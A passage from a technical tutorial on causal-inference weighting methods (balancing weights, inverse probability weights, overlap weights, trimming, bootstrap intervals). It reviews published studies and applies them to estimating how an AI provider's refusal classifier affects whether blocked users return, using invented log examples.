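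The results of trying to repair the balancing weights also fit the explanation poorly. Keele and Grieve used a random forest on a quarter of the patients to find interactions that predicted treatment, then balanced those interactions in the rest. The balance was good, but the estimate fell only to 5.7 points. It fell to 1.7 points after they also included the interactions in a regression model of the outcome.

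The drop to 1.7 is surprising, because adding a linear regression should not change the estimate when the weights already balance the same functions exactly. Without the interactions, the regression only moved the estimate from 6.2 to 6.4. The drop probably came from some difference between the regression and the balance functions, or from imbalance that was not obvious in the plots. An analyst who sees a change like this should find out which of these caused it before preferring the second figure.

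### Features that predict only the treatment

The analyst should leave out features that affect only who gets treated, such as a rollout bucket, but often can't tell which features these are. Choi and Brookhart (2025), in *Modeling Versus Balancing Approaches to Addressing Instrumental Variables in Weighting*, tested whether stable balancing weights handle such features better than two methods that try to pick the right features for a propensity model.

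The outcome-adaptive lasso fits a logistic propensity model with a heavier penalty on features that don't predict the outcome, which pushes their coefficients towards zero. Stable confounder selection ranks the features by how strongly they predict treatment and outcome, adds them in that order, and selects the set where the estimated effect changes least.

Choi and Brookhart simulated each of 32 scenarios 500 times, using 20 or 40 features. Two features were confounders, two predicted only the outcome, two predicted only the treatment, and the rest were irrelevant. The table gives mean squared errors for 500 cases, 40 features, strong treatment-only features and a treatment effect that was the same for everyone. A value of 1 equals the error of a benchmark propensity model that contains only the four features related to the outcome.

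| Weights | Uncorrelated features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic model with every feature | 2.78 | 5.12 |
| Outcome-adaptive lasso | 2.07 | 3.44 |
| Stable confounder selection | 1.85 | 1.68 |
| Stable balancing weights | 1.47 | 0.83 |

Correlation makes overlap worse here, because features that push towards treatment tend to be high together. The share of propensity scores outside the range 0.1 to 0.9 rises from 16% to 36%. In that harder setting, stable weights did better than even the benchmark, which was set up with advance knowledge of which features mattered. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect in 97% of runs, compared with 83% for stable confounder selection.

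The table gives only a narrow comparison, because Choi and Brookhart estimated the ATE and combined every set of weights with a linear outcome regression. In the scenarios shown here, that regression had the correct form, so the estimates would have been nearly unbiased with almost any weights. The errors in the table therefore measure how much noise the weights add. Stable weights should do well on that measure because they are chosen to have minimum variance.

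When the features were uncorrelated, stable weights still had an error 47% above the benchmark. The simulated treatment-only features were also much weaker than a rollout bucket that decides treatment outright. An analyst who can identify the bucket should therefore remove it, even when using balancing weights.

Choi and Brookhart then applied the methods to 996 heart patients, 698 of whom received the drug abciximab during a procedure to open their arteries. The estimated reduction in six-month mortality was 5.2 percentage points with stable balancing weights (standard error 1.7) and 5.5 with ordinary propensity weights (standard error 2.1). As in the catheter example, the two estimates were close, and the one from balancing weights was more precise.

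### Tests that favour the propensity model

Chattopadhyay, Hase and Zubizarreta (2020), in *Balancing vs modeling approaches to weighting in practice*, also compared the approaches on simulated and real data. They recommend balancing unless the analyst knows how treatment was assigned, because balancing systematically gives better balance with less dispersed weights. Their study supports Ben-Michael and Keele's, but the two overlap because Ben-Michael and Keele took their first simulated design partly from it.

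Other simulations have been less favourable. *Benchmarking covariates balancing methods, a simulation study* (Peyrot, Porcher and Petit, 2024) compared IPW with three newer methods. The first, energy balancing, matches the whole distribution of the features, whereas entropy balancing and stable weights match a list of averages. The second, kernel optimal matching, minimises the worst bias that any outcome function in a large class could cause. The third was Zhao's tailored loss for the propensity score. All three should have an advantage when the outcome is a curved function of the features, since they can work without a hand-picked list of squares and interactions.

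The simulated data had ten features, a yes/no outcome and a true effect of zero. Treatment and outcome both depended partly on a yes/no feature multiplied by the square of a continuous one. In the first version of their paper, Peyrot and colleagues found no significant advantage for any of the three methods over IPW. They also found it harder to obtain confidence intervals with the right coverage for the newer methods. Results were similar on PROBITsim, the simulated breastfeeding data of Goetghebeur and colleagues.

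This is evidence against a general claim that newer weights are better, but the simulation is only a mild test of how well methods handle curvature. The curved term for treatment involved the first and second features, and the one for the outcome involved the third and fourth, so a method that missed both curves could still remove most of the confounding by matching the features one at a time. Peyrot and colleagues also designed the simulation to catch methods that perform badly, which makes it less suited to finding the best one.

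Two further comparisons support the propensity model more directly. Unofficial Google Data Science's *To Balance or Not to Balance?* (2016), a blog post with its own simulations, concludes that for an inverse probability estimator, predicting the propensity score accurately matters much more than achieving balance. The simulations in *Propensity score analysis methods with balancing constraints* (2021) compared weights with and without a propensity model under similar balance constraints. With many features, the model improved the estimates. Specifying the model correctly remained important even when the constraints balanced the features well.

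These findings are consistent with those of Ben-Michael and Keele, whose simulated outcomes depended only on the balance functions. When the outcome depends on anything else, only an accurate propensity score protects the estimate from bias. With hundreds of text features, no list of balance functions will include every interaction that affects the outcome, so the accuracy of the propensity model matters more.

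The exception that Chattopadhyay and colleagues make for known assignment applies when an AI provider used a randomised holdout. The provider's knowledge of the assignment rule doesn't help if its classifier used a fixed threshold. The choice between the two kinds of weight mostly concerns cases in between, such as a classifier whose threshold or coverage changed for reasons the provider only partly recorded.

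### Tests on real records

Simulations can't show which kinds of outcome occur in practice. Another test uses real records and outcomes that the treatment could not have affected. The true effect is then zero, so any estimated effect is an error.

Li, Schuemie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies*, did this with 11.4 million patients who had started taking a drug for high blood pressure. They compared nine adjustments based on propensity scores across 12 pairs of treatments, 160 such outcomes and four healthcare databases. Each propensity model had about 12,000 features, far more than in any of the simulations above. None of the nine used optimised balancing weights, so the study doesn't show whether balancing weights or IPW performs better, but it does show how different remedies for extreme weights affect IPW.

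The first remedy, Crump trimming, removes cases from both groups if their propensity scores are very high or very low. Overlap weights and IPW with Crump trimming had the lowest rates of false positives, and both kept every feature within a standardised difference of 0.1. The second remedy, Stürmer trimming, removes the cases whose treatment was least likely given their scores, such as controls with very high scores. IPW with Stürmer trimming had the highest rate of false positives in every database and left many features unbalanced.

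The second remedy would delete the controls with enormous weights, which are also the controls that most resemble the treated users. In safety logs, these would be the few risky conversations that were not blocked, and deleting them would remove most of what can be learned from the logs about blocked users.

One-to-one matching also performed well, but it achieved good balance partly by dropping patients who had no match. In one database, 25.1% of all patients who took the drug metoprolol had an irregular heartbeat, compared with 13.0% of those who were matched. Li, Schuemie and colleagues class matching as a method for estimating the ATT, but this matched estimate describes a noticeably healthier group than all the patients who received the drug.

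A provider with a shadow-mode period can run a stricter version of this test on its own logs. The analyst can treat the users flagged in that period as if the classifier had blocked them, weight the unflagged users to resemble them, and estimate the effect, which should be zero. Doing this with both IPW and balancing weights on the same features would show which gives the smaller error for that traffic. The test is most useful for similar measures that the provider launched without a shadow period, where weighting unflagged users may be the only option.

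## When some treated cases have no comparable controls

When a provider can't create new controls with a randomised holdout or a shadow-mode period, the analyst has to either estimate the effect for a different group of users or make an assumption about the treated users who have no comparable controls.

### Recognising the problem

When no weighted average of the controls reaches the treated group's averages, an optimiser that requires exact balance returns a message that it found no solution. The same message can appear when a solution exists but the software fails to find it. Greifer got it on the job-training data when minimising the largest deviation from equal weights, although minimising the squared weights under the same balance conditions gave a solution. A second measure of evenness is therefore worth trying before concluding that the data allow no solution.

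The multipliers from the dual problem help identify which features are hard to balance. A large multiplier means that relaxing the balance condition on that feature would make the weights much more even. With a tolerance of 0.02 on every feature, Greifer's multiplier was 5.7 for race and 0.04 for 1975 earnings. Raising the tolerance for race to 0.1 increased the ESS from 118.8 to 141.7, but doing the same for 1975 earnings left it at 118.8. In safety logs, the risk score will often have the largest multiplier. Its balance condition is also the one an analyst should be least willing to relax, because the risk score predicts the outcome.

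Propensity-based weights exist as long as the fitted scores stay below 1, so the warning sign with these weights is that a few people carry much of the total weight. Li and colleagues compared medical spending by White and Asian Americans, using inverse probability weights for the combined population. One of the 1,446 Asian respondents carried 33% of her group's total weight because she had the group's highest body mass index. The two groups were less alike after weighting than before.

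Covariate means can also match exactly after weighting even when some treated cases have no comparable controls. Greifer's stable weights matched every mean exactly, with an effective sample size (ESS) of 109. But at one value of the estimated propensity score, the shares of treated people and weighted controls below that value differed by 62 percentage points. Weights from a boosted-tree propensity model reduced that gap to 22 points, but also reduced the ESS to 25. The analyst should therefore compare whole distributions after weighting, especially those of the risk score and the propensity score.

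### Accepting approximate balance

The least drastic response is to keep the ATT as the target, let the weights fall short of exact balance and work out how much harm this could do. Leftover imbalance biases the estimate by the imbalance in each balance function times the slope of the outcome on it. If Bₖ is the steepest slope the analyst considers plausible for φₖ, then

|bias from imbalance| ≤ Σₖ Bₖ × |weighted control mean of φₖ − treated mean of φₖ|.

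Suppose blocked users have an average risk score of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best available weights bring the controls' average to 0.80. Among blocked users, 30% write again, compared with 38% of the weighted controls, so the estimated effect is −8 points. Among the controls, the share who write again falls by 4 points for each 0.1 rise in the score. If the true slope is between zero and twice that, the 0.05 gap in risk accounts for 0 to 4 points of the estimated effect. This bias exaggerates the effect, because the weighted controls are less risky than the blocked users and so more likely to write again. The ATT is then between −8 and −4 points, before allowing for noise.

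The slope is the weak part of this calculation because the analyst fits it to controls, few of whom have scores as high as the blocked users'. People who send the most explicit requests may behave quite differently from the others. The analyst should report that doubling the fitted slope is a judgement. The bound also leaves out any bias from functions missing from the list. With many features, the sum is pessimistic because it adds the errors as if they all went in the same direction.

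For a yes/no outcome, a cruder bound needs no slope. Li and colleagues cite a 1990 result by the economist Charles Manski, which bounds the ATT whenever the outcome has a minimum and a maximum. Suppose 200 of 1,000 blocked users have no comparable controls. Among the other 800, 30% write again, and the weighted estimate without the block is 38%. Among the 200, 10% write again, and without the block anywhere from none to all of them might have. Across all 1,000, the average is 26% with the block and between 30.4% and 50.4% without it, so the ATT is between −24.4 and −4.4 percentage points. The range is 20 points wide because 20% of the blocked users have no comparable controls. This is too wide for many decisions, but it shows how much any narrower answer depends on assumptions about those 200 people.

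### Trimming and capping

Trimming drops cases whose propensity scores exceed a cutoff. Capping keeps them but lowers any weight above a maximum to that maximum. For the ATT, a cutoff of 0.9 corresponds to a maximum weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

The invented logs from the first section show what each does. In them, the classifier blocks 100 of 10,000 ordinary prompts and most of 1,000 risky ones. Blocking lowers continuation by 10 points for ordinary prompts and 5 for risky ones. In the first column below, 100 risky prompts get through, so their propensity score is exactly 0.9 and no cutoff applies. In the second, a better classifier lets only five through, so the score is 0.995. The figures are in percentage points and averaged over repeated samples, so they show bias but not noise.

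| Method | 100 risky prompts get through | 5 risky prompts get through |
|---|---|---|
| True ATT | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| Inverse probability weights | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| Weights capped at 9 | −5.5 | −23.4 |
| Controls above 0.9 dropped | −5.5 | −32.7 |
| Treated and controls above 0.9 dropped | −5.5 | −10.0 |
| Overlap weights | −7.6 | −9.8 |
| Overlap factor on controls only | −2.9 | −7.7 |

IPW is right on average in the second column, but five users carry 91% of the weight and the ESS is 6.

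Dropping only the controls is the worst choice. It removes the five people who resemble the risky blocked users and leaves those users to be compared with people who sent ordinary prompts, which brings back the full raw difference. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Average treatment effect on the treated, under lack of positivity*, found that some researchers trim both groups and others trim only the controls. In their own work, they trimmed only the controls. The blood-pressure study in the previous section is evidence against this, because the rule that deleted the least expected controls gave the most false positives.

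After both groups are dropped, the −10 points is the true effect on the 100 people blocked after ordinary prompts, but it doesn't answer the original question because it leaves out the other 995. In safety logs, the dropped cases will often be the conversations that the measure was built for, as they are here. The analyst should report how many treated cases the cutoff removed and compare their risk scores, topics and outcomes with those of the remaining cases. Li and colleagues note that a cutoff on the propensity score can be hard to interpret, so it helps to restate it in plain terms, such as "first-time requests scoring below 0.9".

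The cutoff can also change the estimate. In Li and colleagues' comparison of White and Hispanic Americans, the estimated difference in annual medical spending was $699 without trimming. It was $611 after discarding people with propensity scores outside 0.01 to 0.99, $1,326 with limits of 0.05 and 0.95, and $1,171 with limits of 0.1 and 0.9. An analyst who sees such estimates before choosing the limits can choose the ones that give a preferred result.

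Liu and colleagues write in their weighting tutorial that capping preserves the original target population but introduces some bias, whereas trimming changes the target. That describes the intention well, but the bias can be very large. In the second column, capping leaves risky prompts with 31% of the controls' weight, although they make up 91% of the blocked conversations. A balance table would show this gap only if it were computed after capping.

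### Overlap weights and the ATO

Li and colleagues derive overlap weights from a general recipe. The analyst chooses a function h(x) for how much each kind of case should count, then gives treated cases the weight h(x)/e(x) and controls the weight h(x)/(1 − e(x)). Choosing h(x) = e(x) gives the ATT, and the controls' weights grow without limit as e(x) approaches 1. Choosing h(x) = e(x)(1 − e(x)) cancels both denominators and leaves

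- 1 − e(x) for a treated case,
- e(x) for a control.

Neither weight can exceed 1. Li and colleagues proved that this choice of h gives the smallest variance of any h in large samples, if outcomes are equally variable for everyone. They calculated the variance for two groups of equal size whose single feature is normally distributed with means two standard deviations apart. It was 11.8 times that of the unweighted difference with inverse probability weights for the ATE, 2.9 times with trimming at 0.1 and 0.9, and 2.2 times with overlap weights.

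The price is a different population. With n₁ treated cases and n₀ controls of some kind, overlap weights give that kind a total weight of n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀) in each group. In the first version of the logs this is 100 × 9,900/10,000 = 99 for ordinary prompts and 900 × 100/1,000 = 90 for risky ones, so

ATO = [99 × (−10) + 90 × (−5)] / 189 = −7.6 points.

Ordinary prompts make up a tenth of the blocked conversations but 52% of the overlap population. With the better classifier, the totals are 99 for ordinary prompts and 5 for risky ones, so ordinary prompts make up 95% of the overlap population, and the ATO is −9.8. The more reliably a classifier blocks risky prompts, the less the users who send them count towards the ATO.

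The ATO and the ATT are equal if blocking affects everyone equally, but there is little reason to expect a persistent attacker and a curious student to react alike. Li and colleagues add that the ATO approximates the ATT if e(x) is small everywhere, since 1 − e(x) is then close to 1. A refusal classifier that works has high scores on risky prompts, so e(x) is not small everywhere.

The ATO also depends on how many controls the provider kept. If, in the first version of the logs, the provider had stored only a random tenth of the unblocked conversations, the totals would be 91 and 10 and the ATO would be −9.5 instead of −7.6. The users, the classifier and the ATT of −5.5 would be unchanged. Two providers can therefore report different ATOs just because they delete logs on different schedules.

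There is still a good case for the ATO. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved*, argue that evidence is most informative for patients who could plausibly have received either treatment. Similarly, the ATO suits a provider deciding whether to move the blocking threshold slightly, since that change affects only borderline prompts. Lu and colleagues recommend describing the overlap population in a table of weighted feature means before looking at outcomes. For a refusal classifier, that table should include the risk score and show the blocked users' unweighted means alongside. Overlap weighting doesn't help when a fixed threshold on a score among the features determines what is blocked, because every overlap weight is then zero.

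### Staying closer to the ATT

Two proposals try to gain some of the stability of overlap weights while moving less far from the ATT.

Liu and colleagues multiply each control's ATT weight by the overlap factor e(x)(1 − e(x)), which gives e(x)², and leave the treated cases unweighted. In a simulation with poor overlap and a correct propensity model, this "overlap weighted ATT" had a root mean squared error of 0.66, compared with 1.19 for ordinary ATT weights. But they measured each method's error against that method's own target, and the target of the overlap weighted ATT isn't an average effect for any group of people.

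The last row of the table above shows why. In the first version of the logs, the method gives −2.9 points, although blocking lowers continuation by at least 5 points on every kind of prompt. The squared scores make the weighted controls 99% risky, compared with 90% for the blocked conversations, so some of the difference between the groups is confounding. The same problem appears in one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, where the treatment adds 20 to everyone's outcome. With a misspecified propensity model, their method's bias was 24.83% of its target and its root mean squared error was 4.43. Since that error can't be smaller than the bias, the target is at most 17.8, which is below the true effect of 20.

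Giving the treated cases the factor e(x)(1 − e(x)) as well would fix this. Both groups would then have the same mix of features, and cases with scores of about two-thirds would get the most emphasis. The estimates become −5.1 and −5.8 in the two versions of the logs, both close to the ATT. With the better classifier, though, the same five controls still have 83% of the weight, so the corrected estimate is hardly more precise than IPW.

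Barnard, Huling and Wolfson (2025), in *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations*, relax only the balance conditions that cause trouble. They divide the balance functions into two sets, c and g, and give weights to treated cases as well as controls. For the ATT, the weights are the most even ones that satisfy two conditions:

- the weighted means of c in both groups equal the original treated means;
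- the weighted means of g in the two groups equal each other, whatever value that turns out to be.

These are ordinary balancing weights with exact balance if g is empty, and a balancing version of overlap weights if c is empty. When neither is empty, the analyst keeps the treated group's profile on the features in c and lets it shift on those in g, and the weighted treated and control groups still match exactly on both sets.

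If the outcomes are linear in the balance functions, the resulting error is

(change in the effect per unit of g) × (weighted mean of g − treated mean of g).

The error is zero if the functions in g don't alter the effect of treatment, even if they strongly predict the outcome. With overlap weights, that condition must hold for every feature. In the logs with the better classifier, riskiness is the only feature. Putting it in g lowers the share of risky prompts from 91% to 5%. The effect differs by 5 points between risky prompts and the others, so the error is 4.3 points. The estimate is −9.8, the same as with overlap weights.

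Barnard and colleagues offer two ways to choose g when subject knowledge doesn't settle it. Both repeatedly move a function into g until a solution exists. The first picks the function that best predicts treatment, and the second picks the one that appears to alter the effect least. They tested both in 72 simulated scenarios with 20 or 100 features, using the ATE as the target. With the correct g, their weights had the lowest mean squared error in almost every scenario where a solution existed. With g chosen from the data, one of the two versions generally did better than both approximate balance and overlap weights, except where effects hardly varied. In those scenarios, approximate balance tended to have the lowest error despite its bias. The first version did better with 100 features and the second with 20. This gives an analyst some guidance on which to use, but the simulated outcomes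 were all linear in the features.

In their second application, Barnard and colleagues used a randomised trial of intensive follow-up for frequent hospital patients in New Jersey to estimate the programme's effect in a Midwestern health system. The trial's patients were 84.9% non-white, compared with 13.6% in the health system. With race as the only member of g, the weights balanced everything else, and the resulting estimate pointed to a possible rise in readmissions, whereas the other methods' estimates pointed to a fall. None of these results was statistically significant. The new population was about 80% non-white, which is close to the trial and far from the health system, although Barnard and colleagues describe it as slightly modified.

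The first selection rule is risky for safety logs because the function that best predicts treatment will usually be the risk score. Moving it into g would turn the ATT into an effect on milder prompts without any warning. It would be safer to keep the risk score in c and fill g by hand with features that make balance difficult but probably don't change how people react to a block, such as rare languages or device types. If there is still no solution, the controls are not risky enough, and no division of the features between g and c will help.

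### Extrapolating with an outcome model

The remaining option is to keep the whole treated group and predict what the controls can't show. The usual way is to fit a model m̂(x) of the outcome among the controls and use it to correct the weighted average:

estimated mean Y(0) = Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ + (treated mean of m̂ − weighted control mean of m̂).

If m̂ is linear, the bracket is the leftover imbalance times the fitted slopes. The bias bound uses the same product, but here the analyst subtracts the bias instead of allowing for it. In the example with average risk scores of 0.85 and 0.80, the fitted slope of 4 points per 0.1 lowers the missing average from 38% to 36% and changes the estimated effect from −8 to −6 points. This estimate applies to everyone who was blocked, but it assumes that the fitted line holds beyond the controls' range of risk scores.

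Allowing negative weights has a similar effect. Suppose three controls have risk scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the treated group averages 0.8. No weighted average of the controls can reach 0.8 without a negative weight, but weights of −0.67, 0.33 and 1.33, which sum to 1, do. If the controls represent groups in which 60%, 50% and 40% of users write again, these weights give 30%, the same value as extending a straight line through the three points to 0.8. If the shares were 50%, 30% and 10%, the weights would give −10%, which is impossible. Both results fall on a straight line because, as Greifer notes, linear regression is equivalent to stable balancing weights with exact balance and no lower limit on the weights. An analyst who removes the limit to get rid of an error message has therefore switched to linear regression, probably without meaning to.

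Many analysts combine weights with an outcome model in the hope of having two chances to be right. Bruns-Smith, Dukes and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented balancing weights as linear regression*, showed that when both parts are linear in the same functions, the combination is itself a single linear regression. The one-feature case shows how. Let d be the original gap in means between treated and controls, and suppose the weights are a linear function of the feature, may be negative and close a share a of that gap. The weighted average of the outcomes then equals the plain control average plus a × d times the ordinary least-squares slope. The outcome model adds (1 − a) × d times its own slope. Altogether,

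estimated mean Y(0) = control average + d × [a × (least-squares slope) + (1 − a) × (model slope)].

If the model is a ridge regression, which shrinks slopes towards zero to reduce noise, the weights undo part of the shrinkage. Bruns-Smith and colleagues proved that using ridge penalties for both the model and the weights is equivalent to fitting one ridge regression with less shrinkage. The combined estimate is therefore no more reliable than that single regression for treated cases outside the range of the controls. With non-negative weights the equivalence is not exact, but the correction still depends on a slope estimated where there are controls.

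How much to shrink that slope matters a great deal when features outnumber comparable controls, as they often will with text embeddings. The standard method chooses the penalty that gives the best predictions for held-out controls. Yang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Balancing for High-Dimensional Causal Extrapolation*, point out that this penalty need not be the best for the treated cases, whose features differ. Their method starts from any set of weights that sum to 1 and adds a ridge correction. It chooses the penalty to minimise the estimated error in the average outcome the treated group would have had without the safety measure. That error comes partly from leftover imbalance and partly from the noise created by concentrating weight on a few controls. When the weights depend on the treated cases' features, the method needs a separate sample of treated cases to estimate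 the error fairly.

In the job-training data, this reduced the error of balancing weights based on squared weights when the groups differed most. A harder test used measurements of single cells after genetic changes, with 48 control profiles and 500 features. Standard balancing weights concentrated on a few controls and still barely reduced the imbalance. The ridge correction lowered the prediction error of every set of starting weights in most comparisons with weak overlap. An analyst with 48 unblocked risky conversations and a 500-number embedding would face much the same problem. Yang and colleagues derive their error formula from a linear model with random coefficients, so the tuning accounts for noise in the slopes but not for a change in behaviour that begins beyond the range of the controls.

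### Comparing the ATT with the ATO

Ben-Michael and Keele suggest that analysts who are unsure whether overlap is good enough estimate both the ATT, using balancing weights, and the ATO, using overlap weights. If the results agree, they count this as evidence that the ATT can be identified, meaning that enough data of the same kind would determine its value. If the results diverge, they would treat only the ATO as identified.

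The difference between the two estimates has two components:

estimated ATT − estimated ATO = (true ATT − true ATO) + (error in the ATT estimate − error in the ATO estimate).

If the ATT and ATO estimates agree, the difference between the true effects and the difference between the estimation errors add up to roughly zero, but each could still be large. A gap between the estimates is due to error in the ATT estimate if the true effects are equal and the ATO estimate is accurate. In Ben-Michael and Keele's simulations, the true effects are equal except in one version of the third design.

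In that version, by a rough calculation, the ATT is about 5.2 and the ATO about 4.9, even where overlap is best and balancing weights estimate the ATT well. An analyst who had enough data to detect that difference and followed the advice would discard a good estimate. The same would happen in the invented logs with 100 risky controls, where −5.5 and −7.6 are both correct.

Agreement between the ATT and ATO estimates can be just as misleading, because a hidden confounder or a missing interaction can push both in the same direction. For the heart catheter patients, the two estimates were nearly equal, which Ben-Michael and Keele present as a success for balancing weights. But two later estimates that allowed for interactions in the outcome were less than half as large. If those are closer to the truth, the ATT and ATO estimates agreed because they shared a bias.

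A more basic objection is that identifying the ATT depends on how cases came to be treated and on what the analyst assumes about outcomes. If a classifier always blocks the most extreme prompts, the two estimates can agree even though the logs contain no evidence of what the people who sent those prompts would have done without a block.

Barnard and colleagues interpret agreement between estimates differently. In a study of arterial catheters in 2,522 ventilated patients, exact balancing weights had no solution. Approximate balancing weights, overlap weights and their own weights all gave similar estimates, which they took as a likely sign that the effect varied little. This interpretation assumes that the estimates are sound, while Ben-Michael and Keele's assumes that the effects are similar, and the data can't establish both at once. Lu and colleagues more cautiously treat a gap between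 the ATE and the ATO as a sign of either poor overlap or varying effects.

The comparison is still worth making, because a large gap is a reason to investigate and the analyst can often find its source. The analyst can estimate the effect within bands of the risk score that contain plenty of controls, then average those effects using first the treated group's mix and then the overlap population's. In the first version of the invented logs, ordinary prompts make up 10% of the treated group and 52% of the overlap population, and the effect is 5 points larger for them. That predicts a gap of 2.1 points, the full difference between −5.5 and −7.6. If the effect had been the same in every band and the gap had remained, the ATT weights would be the more likely cause, and the analyst should check their balance and concentration again. This calculation leaves out bands without controls, so even a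 fully explained gap is no evidence about the effect on the users in those bands.

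## Standard errors and hidden confounders

All the estimates in the previous sections need a margin of error. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method whose intervals would contain the true effect in 95% of repeated samples. For safety logs, the method has to account for random variation in what each user does, variation in the weights depending on which users are in the logs, and correlation between conversations by the same user. The interval still doesn't account for bias from hidden confounders, which needs a separate calculation.

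### Noise in the outcomes

Suppose for now that the weights are fixed. Ben-Michael, Feller and Keele (2026), in *A Weighting Framework for Clusters as Confounders in Observational Studies*, give this formula for the squared standard error of the ATT:

(1/n₁²) Σ over treated of (Yᵢ − Ȳ₁)² + Σ over controls of wᵢ²(Yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ))².

Here n₁ is the number of treated cases, Ȳ₁ is their average outcome, the control weights wᵢ sum to 1, and m̂(x) is a model's prediction of the outcome without the measure. The second term subtracts m̂(x) because only the part of the outcome that the features can't predict counts as noise.

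In the risk-score example, 20% of the 100 blocked users sent another harmful prompt, so the first term is 0.2 × 0.8/100 = 0.0016. With stable weights on x and x², noise from the controls had a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, so the second term is about 0.0018. The square root of their sum gives a standard error of 5.9 points. The estimated effect of −9 points therefore has a 95% interval from about −20.5 to 2.5 points.

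That interval applies only to these 100 users. The next 100 may have a different mix of risk scores, so the analyst adds the variance of m̂(x) among the treated, divided by n₁, to the squared standard error. This raises the standard error to 6.4 points.

### Estimated weights and repeated users

The weights aren't fixed, because the analyst computed them from the same logs. For the ATE, treating estimated inverse probability weights as known gives standard errors that tend to be too large. Reifeis and Hudgens (2020), in *On variance of the treatment effect in the treated*, showed that for the ATT, standard errors computed this way can be too large or too small. They instead treat the propensity model and the effect as one system of equations and derive the variance from the whole system.

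Dependence between conversations can matter more. Suppose each user contributes ten conversations, and the outcomes of any two conversations from the same user have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of an average is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what the formula for independent cases gives, so the standard error is nearly twice as large.

A bootstrap can handle both problems. It imitates repeated sampling by drawing new datasets from the logs:

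1. Draw users at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the logs. Keep all of each user's conversations.
2. Recompute everything that came from the data, including the scaling of the features, the weights and any tolerance chosen from the data.
3. Compute the effect.

After a thousand resamples, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the estimates form the 95% interval. Soriano, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) use this method in *Interpretable Sensitivity Analysis for Balancing Weights*, solving the balancing problem again in each resample. They draw treated and control cases together, so the size of each group also varies.

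Ben-Michael and colleagues advise clustering standard errors at the level where treatment is assigned. For a refusal classifier, resampling users is safer than resampling prompts, even though treatment may seem to be assigned prompt by prompt, because one person's prompts resemble each other and blocked prompts therefore cluster by user. If the provider switched the classifier on customer by customer, the analyst should resample customers. A rollout that compares two or three countries has too few units for any resampling scheme to give a reliable interval.

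Some resamples may have no solution. In the risk-score example, only one control had the top score of 3, and 37% of resamples of 1,100 users leave that person out. The remaining controls then cannot be weighted to match exactly the riskier treated group's average score of 2.5. If an analyst discards the failed runs, the interval is based only on resamples that include that person.

### When the usual intervals fail

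Intervals of the form "estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" assume that the estimate is roughly normally distributed. *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (Ma and Wang, 2018) shows when this assumption fails for weights of 1/e(x), which grow without bound as the propensity score e(x) approaches 0. The same argument applies to the ATT, where the weights grow without bound as the score approaches 1.

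Suppose the share of cases with scores within a small distance t of 1 shrinks in proportion to t^(γ−1). If γ is above 2, the weighted outcomes have finite variance and the estimate is approximately normal in large samples. If γ is below 2, the variance is infinite, and the estimate converges more slowly to a heavy-tailed and possibly skewed distribution. A flat histogram of scores near 1 corresponds to γ = 2, and one that keeps rising towards 1 suggests that γ is below 2. An effective refusal classifier tends to produce a rising histogram because it blocks almost every risky prompt.

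The ordinary bootstrap fails in the same circumstances. A few controls with very large weights dominate the estimate, and the resamples can only reuse those controls, so they don't reflect how the estimate would change if new logs contained a control with a still larger weight. *Estimating quantile treatments without strict overlap* (2025) describes this failure as well known for any average with infinite variance. Ma and Wang instead draw smaller samples without replacement, compute a t-statistic in each, and correct for the bias that trimming causes.

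A simulation in Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, shows that poor overlap can make bootstrap intervals miss the true value too often in small samples. The intervals were meant to miss it 10% of the time. With 200 cases and good overlap, they missed it 10.3% and 10.9% of the time in two settings. When some probabilities came close to zero, they missed it 13.5% and 18.8% of the time.

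*Inference on Finite Population Treatment Effects Under Limited Overlap* (Hong, Leung and Li, 2018) has a more hopeful result for experiments that randomise within groups of similar cases. The usual standard errors remain valid in large samples even as the chance of one treatment shrinks towards zero, but the samples have to be larger. Such an experiment resembles a randomised holdout. A provider that holds out 50 flagged users spread over ten kinds of request has about five per kind, and the millions of other conversations in its logs don't make up for having so few.

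*How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?* (Dorn, 2025) gives a method that makes the ordinary confidence interval usable in some settings where the variance is infinite. The method caps the weights, relaxes the cap as the data grow, and uses an outcome model to remove most of the bias from capping. In simulations with very weak overlap, its 95% intervals contained the true ATE 93.5% of the time with 10,000 cases and 95.3% with 100,000.

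Dorn also reanalysed the heart catheter patients. When a common trimming rule discards 18% of them, the estimated increase in deaths is 5.8 percentage points (standard error 1.7). Dorn's method keeps every patient, and the estimate is 6.1 points (standard error 1.8). The theory extends to the ATT, but it needs an outcome model that is accurate where the weights are capped. For a refusal classifier, the weights are capped on the prompts with the fewest controls to fit that model on. The theory also requires every case to have some chance of either treatment, which a fixed threshold rules out.

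### Why a narrow interval can be wrong

The standard error measures only noise, not the bias from leftover imbalance or from anything the balance functions leave out. Stable balancing weights minimise the sum of squared weights, which largely determines the width of the confidence interval. The method is therefore designed to produce a narrow interval, whether or not the balance functions are the right ones.

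Suppose the risk-score example had 100 times as many users in the same proportions. The true effect is −9 points, but stable weights that balance only x would give an estimate of −5.3, with a 95% interval from −6.4 to −4.3. Weights from the observed propensity scores would give a slightly wider interval, from −10.1 to −7.9, centred on the true effect. The bootstrap wouldn't reveal the error in the first estimate, because the weights would leave out x² in every resample too.

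The variance formula from Ben-Michael and colleagues requires the bias from imbalance to be negligible relative to the standard error. If the bias is half a standard error, a nominal 95% interval contains the truth 92% of the time. Coverage falls to 83% when the bias is one standard error and to 48% when it is two. The analyst should therefore compare the bound on imbalance bias from the previous section with the standard error. More data shrinks the standard error but not the bias from a missing function, so this problem is worse in large logs.

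### Customers and surfaces as confounders

Some confounders are shared by a group of users. A security firm that builds on a provider's model may send many prompts that trigger the classifier, and its staff will return the next day because their job requires it. Users of the same service's chat app and coding tool may differ just as much. The provider may not have recorded what makes a group different, but it knows which group each user belongs to.

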